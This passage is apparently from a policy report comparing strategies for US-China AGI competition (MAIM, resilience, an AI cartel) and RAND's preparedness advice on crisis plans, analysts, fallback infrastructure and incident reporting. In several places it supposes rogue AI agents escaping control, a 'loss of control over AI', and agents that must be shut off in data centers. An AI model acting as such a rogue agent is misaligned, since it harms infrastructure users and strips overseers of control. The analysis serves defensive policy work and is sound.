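The benefit of a shorter period depends on how much danger speed adds. Suppose uncertainty creates a 2% chance of war each year. The total risk is then about 26% over 15 years, but only about 10% over five. If rushing to finish in five years triples the annual risk to 6%, the total is about 27% and the advantage disappears.

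Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed adds a lot of danger. Competition already leads companies to cut corners. Outside testers often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes delayed releasing models for many months. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can intervene.

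Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote has made Kreps's range look too long. If the period of uncertainty is already short, shortening it further would bring less benefit.

Kreps's argument relies at least as much on openness as on speed. She assumes governments can see roughly how capable their rivals' systems are, but recognizes that a country that reveals more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage. A frantic race gives both sides more reason to keep secrets. Chinese leaders would also be unlikely to trust a reassuring forecast from an American simulator, and might even worry that Washington was using it to plan a surprise.

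Brundage would instead have countries agree on basic standards for safety and security, verify that they are followed, and reward compliance. He thinks advanced chips and large data centers are visible enough to support a verification system modeled partly on international nuclear inspections. Inspectors could try to account for how a country used most of its computing power, which would leave less for secret projects. Penalties could range from losing access to chips to, in extreme cases, military action. Such military action would resemble MAIM, but it would follow a breach of an agreed rule.

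### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the last two contributors, are more pessimistic about inspections. They argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes throughout the economy. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's other weapons, but inspecting an AI model closely enough to rule out military uses might reveal both military and commercial secrets.

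They therefore propose to control how countries build AI into weapons, not the underlying technology. A small group of leading countries and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree to make military AI recognizable. It might carry a verifiable digital watermark, run on special hardware, or keep a record of its decisions that people could check. Countries outside the group would have to adopt the same standards to buy advanced military AI from its members.

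If this strategy worked, governments would have less reason to suspect that every civilian data center contained a hidden weapon. They could also negotiate limits on particular weapons if those became too dangerous or expensive.

Vaynman and Volpe think companies might join the cartel out of self-interest, for instance if governments bought only from members. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because companies could have lost up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. The closest model for the cartel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and set stricter rules for outsiders.

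A watermark can show that a system is military, but a cheater would leave it off, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a system is civilian. Special hardware might help more if inspectors could see that a weapon contained no ordinary chips, though a country could still switch the chips after the inspectors left.

Vaynman and Volpe also argue that the cartel could work only if reaching AGI first would not give a country a massive advantage it could use to eliminate its rivals, any secret lead would be short, and the rules would not expose valuable corporate information. The cartel would thus be easiest to form if change is gradual, as Mazarr expects. In the world that Hendrycks and Khoja fear, the reward for cheating would probably be too great.

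### Which strategies fit together

The table compares what each proposal would mean for US policy.

| Proposal | Should the US protect its leading AI projects? | Should it threaten China's? | Pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Not so heavily that it looks like an escalation | Yes, if they try for dominance | Slower on the riskiest methods |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Yes | No, and it should promise not to attack first | Fast enough to keep up |
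| AGI Rideout | Yes | No | No set pace |
| Kreps's faster race | Not addressed, but rivals should be able to see progress | No | Faster |
| AI cartel | Not addressed | No | No set pace |

MAIM conflicts most clearly with the two RAND strategies based on resilience. It works only if leading AI projects stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, however, want to make such projects harder to attack. The United States also couldn't credibly promise never to strike first while threatening to do so.

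MAIM is still compatible with some kinds of resilience. A government could protect hospitals, power grids and water systems while leaving its most advanced data centers exposed. This would reduce the harm from criminals or rogue AI agents without making it safer for the country to attempt a bid for dominance.

Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout fit together well because both reduce the benefits of attacking. The main difficulty would be Rideout's countermeasures, which could undermine the reassurance Mazarr wants if they included tools for breaking into Chinese military networks. Mazarr's own plan has a similar tension, since it combines openness about American intentions with hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry. The US government could perhaps publish test results and keep locations secret, but Chinese officials might doubt results they couldn't check.

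Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection divides these measures into protecting potential targets, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring a rival. A country can't maximize all three, because reassuring a rival by staying vulnerable conflicts with protection, and forces that can retaliate can also attack, which makes reassurance harder. Sharing technology may ease a rival's suspicions but also make the rival more capable.

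Some measures have few such drawbacks. Better ways to identify who carried out a cyberattack would discourage secret sabotage, and backup systems threaten nobody. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. This restraint has no downside, but it is hard to enforce when companies are looking for investors. Jackson argues that resilience is part of competition, so even people who mainly want to beat China have a reason to support it.

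The cartel and Brundage's standards could each add to either resilience strategy. A faster race fits less well with them, because companies trying to finish as soon as possible will resist the extra cost of protection. A faster race also conflicts with MAIM, which is meant to stop the method most likely to speed up research.

### Finding common ground

Most of these strategies aim to prevent war. In their March 2026 paper, Predd and colleagues treat a stable security architecture as only one of two conditions for benefiting from AI. The other is that people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI.

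The two conditions depend on each other. Countries on the edge of war are unlikely to keep people in charge of decisions that machines can make faster. A stable peace would still be a poor result if AI systems made all the important decisions and nobody could overrule them. MAIM and Rideout contribute mainly to the security architecture, while Mazarr's broader resilience program, which includes AI alignment and control, contributes to both conditions.

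On 30 March 2026, Fudan University in Shanghai published an introduction to a Chinese translation of the paper. The introduction, by Yuan Luming, a research assistant at the university's AI governance center, emphasizes human agency and "optionality", meaning that people should keep the ability to choose a different path later. Frelinger and Mueller similarly try to maximize American leaders' long-term options.

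The editors at Fudan were most struck by the argument that Washington and Beijing, despite their rivalry, both want to avoid losing the ability to determine their own future. Their introduction is friendly but isn't a formal reply, and a disclaimer attributes the views in the translation only to the paper's authors. The introduction shows that some Chinese scholars find the argument worth circulating, but it is weak evidence of what their government would accept.

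The two countries' shared interest is clearest in preventing a loss of control over AI, which could take away both countries' ability to govern themselves. But each government may also believe that it would lose this ability if the other led in AI, and could treat this as a reason to race. An agreement would therefore have to reassure each country about its rival's AI as well as its own.

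## What RAND advises governments to prepare

Rideout and mutual restraint are strategies for dealing with a rival over many years. RAND researchers also recommend preparations that a government could start now, whichever strategy it follows.

Some of this advice comes from RAND's researchers and some from participants in the crisis exercises. The two are easy to confuse because the researchers also write up the participants' requests. Participants asked for what they felt they lacked during a two-hour crisis, with little time to consider the cost, law and side effects that a recommendation should also take into account.

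| Preparation | What exercise participants asked for | What RAND researchers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency plans | Thresholds for declaring a national crisis | Plans and tools developed long before a crisis |
| Analysis of AI systems | Staff who can check a company's claims or study an unfamiliar model | Officials who understand AI, and fast investigation of incidents |
| Resilient infrastructure | Stronger cyber defenses, backups and selective shutdown | The same, with older or manual systems to fall back on |
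| Contact with China | A back channel for discussing rogue agents | Regular talks and small confidence-building steps |

### Plans written before a crisis

The RAND center's web page *Planning and Preparedness* presents the need to plan early as a common finding of the center's research. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) use historical examples to argue for early planning. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each forced an American president to abandon an existing strategy. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest situations that might result. They think AI could disrupt US strategy in the same way this decade, perhaps during the current presidential term.

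These are all cases in which planning failed, so they don't show how much a plan would have helped. The Covid-19 pandemic is a useful test because White House staff had written a 69-page playbook for disease outbreaks in 2016, and in 2019 the government had rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic that began in China. The American response in early 2020 was still slow and confused. A plan for an AI crisis would need money, regular practice and someone in charge of it, and it would have to survive a change of president.

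The exercises are more useful for deciding what the plans should contain than for showing that governments need them. Officials in Robot Insurgency did not know who had attacked them during the first turn, so a plan that begins by identifying the attacker would have been useless when they needed it most.

Emergency managers often avoid this problem by planning for the damage instead of the cause. Suppose a government worries about five possible attackers and six kinds of damage, such as a power cut or a loss of hospital records. It would need 30 plans to address each combination separately. Six plans for the damage and five short supplements about the attackers would cover the same combinations, and officials could start using the damage plans immediately.

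### People who can analyze AI systems quickly

The case for this capability is the strongest of the four, because the same gap appeared in exercises about different crises. Girven lists credible technical verification and rapid analysis of AI threats among the common themes of the six Two Moonshots runs. Participants in Robot Insurgency and the European cyber exercises had similar needs. The conflicting claims about AGI in September 2026 showed that the problem also exists outside RAND's scenarios.

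Other organizations give much the same advice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) draws on a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Its policy options include giving the government its own ability to test advanced models. CNAS (2025) recommends that the government make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, its lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly. This agreement is encouraging, but the recommendations are not fully independent of RAND, since RAND experts took part in the Capitol meeting.

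Hiring AI experts would be difficult. The Federation of American Scientists warns that government recruitment is slow compared with the pace of AI, and AI companies can pay far more. The government could borrow experts from the companies in an emergency, as some Robot Insurgency participants suggested. But the engineers who know most about a misbehaving agent may work for the company that built it, which has a reason to downplay what went wrong.

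A government team would also need access to companies' records, such as the logs that let OpenAI explain the Hugging Face incident. The meeting's participants therefore discussed secure channels for companies to report incidents without fearing "unclear or punitive responses".

Such protection should have limits, or companies would have less reason to prevent incidents. American aviation offers a possible model. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional rule violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

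### Infrastructure that works without AI

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that the trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. Jackson thinks AI agents will make such accidents more common, because the agents act quickly and unpredictably inside systems that are already complicated.

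For example, a company's AI purchasing agent might order thousands of parts when it needs one. If the supplier's AI agent accepts the order and diverts stock from other customers, those customers' factories may stop. A limit on how many parts the purchasing agent can order per hour would contain the mistake.

Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep older or manual ways of working, even if less efficient, and develop ways to quickly identify the cause of an incident. Data centers should be able to shut off one customer's AI system without cutting off everyone else. This is hard now because many customers share the same building, and one misbehaving system's activity is difficult to distinguish from the rest.

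Local officials may also lack the authority to act. Firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear who can cut the power to a data center when an AI agent inside it may be disrupting the electricity grid. Jackson wants state and local governments to settle this in advance, so they don't have to negotiate while the damage spreads.

The exercises support only part of this program. Jackson cites them as evidence of the lack of fallbacks, the difficulty of knowing what to shut down, and the delay caused by not knowing who is responsible. The other proposals draw on Cold War civil defense, preparations for terrorism after 2001, and earlier AI research. Jackson also credits conversations with colleagues and with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet for help brainstorming ideas.

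The proposals may still be good, but not all of them are findings from dozens of exercises. Real accidents are better evidence for some of them. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Jackson cites estimates that this cost American companies more than $5 billion. No AI agent was involved, and an agent that acted faster and less predictably than the update could do more harm.

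### Resilience as a way to compete

Jackson argues that resilience could decide who wins the competition over AI. Reaching AGI first brings benefits over time rather than all at once, along with continuing costs from accidents, misuse and social disruption. The long-run outcome depends on the total benefit that remains after those costs. Building on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Jackson compares this to a marathon that begins where the sprint to AGI ends.

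Jackson illustrates the point with a runner-up that starts later but has 5% lower costs. The table works through this idea with numbers that are not Jackson's. Each country gets benefits worth 100 a year once it has AGI, and the runner-up starts three years after the leader.

| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | When the runner-up's total overtakes the leader's |
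|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 243 years |
| 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 6 years |
| 103 | −3 | 2.15 | The runner-up is always ahead |

A small advantage in resilience can therefore reverse the result, but only if AI's costs nearly equal or exceed its benefits. Jackson recognizes that resilience matters more as the risks grow, and describes the costs of incidents so far as relatively modest. If they stay that way, a slightly more resilient rival is unlikely to overtake a country with a three-year lead.

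The example also leaves out what resilience costs. When the leader's costs are 95, the runner-up's advantage saves it 4.75 a year, so resilience must cost less than that for the runner-up to come out ahead of a leader without it. Jackson also assumes that the leader can't use its early years to hold others back permanently. When accidents spread across borders, the leader's AI may harm the runner-up before the runner-up gets any benefits from its own.

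Even so, the argument is right that not all spending on safety reduces speed, contrary to the usual picture of a race. Many of Jackson's measures concern how people use AI rather than how developers build it. For example, a hospital that practices working without its AI system doesn't slow down an AI laboratory. Most of the measures also help before anyone knows whether an incident was an accident, a crime or an attack.

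### A crisis channel with China

Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue agents. Chase and Marcellino (2025), in *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation*, recommend a slower approach through expert working groups, gradual confidence-building measures, and "Track 1.5" dialogues between officials and people outside government.

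The link between the exercise and this recommendation is weak. Chase and Marcellino reached their recommendation by examining the two countries' incentives across the five national security problems, and RAND published it two months before the Robot Insurgency report. It is mildly reassuring that two methods led to similar advice, though both come from RAND.

The slow and fast forms of contact would probably work best together. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an agent on Chinese computers is attacking American power companies. Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether this was true, a mistake or a trick to get access to their networks. They could decide more easily if engineers from both countries had already agreed on what evidence to send, such as the addresses of the affected computers, and how to preserve records.

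A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Chinese leaders may see such calls as a way for Washington to manage the consequences of its own provocations. A technical channel for accidents might be less sensitive, but the two governments should still test it regularly, including when relations are bad.

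### Europe starts from a weaker position

The December 2025 study by Negele and colleagues shows how the same concern can lead to different advice. They find that Europe doesn't follow frontier AI closely enough, lags on key measures of competitiveness and has limited leverage over the supply of AI. Its strategies are fragmented between the European Union and national governments.

A European crisis plan could therefore depend on help from a foreign AI company, or from a foreign government that has other priorities. The US government can at least call in the head of a leading AI company based in its own country.

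Negele and colleagues don't begin with crisis plans. They want the president of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report" on three questions:

- how Europe can benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign
- how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change
- how it can strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity

The lead author would need technical credibility, the highest political standing, a small team of experts, and the freedom to write independently. The team would ideally finish within six months and present the report to the European Council, where national leaders meet.

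Another report could help in a possible emergency because the EU can do little on defense or taxation without its member states, and a respected figure might get them to agree on what the problem is. Some may find this response too timid, but the speed of AI progress is a stronger objection. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will almost triple while the team is writing.

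Governments may also agree on a strategy and then not carry it out. Mario Draghi had this kind of standing when he wrote his 2024 report on European competitiveness, but a year later the EU had carried out only a small part of what it recommended. Some preparations, such as testing whether hospitals can cope without their networks, don't need a continental strategy and could start while the team works.

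### What governments had done by December 2026

Several measures in 2026 resembled parts of this advice, but RAND may not have caused them. California's legislature, for instance, passed an AI safety bill in 2024, before RAND had published most of its work on AGI, though the governor vetoed it.

The September 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel with China come closest to what RAND advises. They combine the regular talks that Chase and Marcellino recommend with something like the emergency contact that exercise participants wanted. Their value will depend on what the two governments have agreed to report, and how soon.

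On 4 October, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested a coordination hub modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which is also under the director. An intelligence chief is well placed to combine secret reports about foreign AI. But keeping water systems running during an AI accident requires other skills, and most of the people who have them work for companies and local governments.

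The Australian Medicare breach showed that only the developer may know what its agent has done. State laws address this problem. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026, describe the main requirements.

| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports within 15 days |
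| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | From the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August and told the agency on 10 September. Counted from 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August. However, the breach happened 54 days before 12 August, and a reporting deadline doesn't help with incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

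The state laws might not have helped Australia either. Companies report to American state authorities, which would then have to warn Australia. California's definition of a critical incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a breach that exposed some government files might not qualify.

These measures mostly improve the flow of information. They don't give hospitals a way to work without AI or settle who can shut down part of a data center. RAND set its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead, so the crises that participants discussed in spring 2025 were set no later than about autumn 2026. A government that had taken only these steps would still have had most of the infrastructure gaps those participants found.

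### Costs and objections

Preparation can look like an attempt to gain an advantage over a rival. In the 1970s, some American analysts saw the Soviet civil defense program as a sign that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Chinese officials might interpret a large American resilience program the same way, particularly if the United States was also trying to build AGI faster.

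The risk varies widely between measures. Backup generators for hospitals are unlikely to alarm anyone, but secret plans to disable Chinese data centers could, and a contingency plan for a Chinese lead in AGI might well include them. Chorev and Predd want planners to look for ways to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness" as well as reduce risks. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the plans harder to present as purely defensive. The government could publish its plans for accidents and discuss them with China, while keeping military plans separate.

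Emergency shutdown powers raise the civil-rights objection that some Robot Insurgency participants made. In August 2011, for example, San Francisco's regional transit agency cut mobile phone service in some of its stations to disrupt a planned protest, which also cut off passengers who might have needed to call for help.

Legislators could reduce this danger by limiting shutdowns to particular systems, making each order expire after a few days unless a court extends it, and requiring the government to publish its reasons. Jackson's proposal for selective shutdown in data centers would also help, because an official who can isolate one AI system has less excuse for disconnecting a neighborhood. But selective shutdown would make it easier to silence one organization without anyone else noticing, so independent review would still be necessary.

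The most practical problem is choosing what to pay for. Jackson's paper alone contains about two dozen sets of measures, from teaching people to check AI's answers to supporting displaced workers, and it doesn't rank them or estimate their costs. Even if the measures are all "no-regret", a government that spends its whole budget on useful but minor ones may regret not funding a more important one.

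A rough calculation would help governments decide which measures to fund. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an AI accident that costs the country $5 billion, about as much as the CrowdStrike failure cost American companies, so the expected loss is $250 million a year. A program that halves the chance saves $125 million a year on average, which makes it worth buying at $100 million a year but not at $200 million. The probability is hard to estimate, but ranges from several experts would be enough to show which measures are worthwhile at almost any plausible value.

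Without such estimates, governments could start with measures that are cheap, take a long time to set up and make other measures work better. A team of 200 analysts at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, while giving each of America's roughly 6,000 hospitals $1 million for backup systems would cost $6 billion. The team should probably come first, along with a legal right to see companies' records, because the analysts could help the government decide which hospitals and power companies to protect next. Meanwhile, hospitals could practice working for a day without AI, which costs much less than new equipment and would show them what to buy.
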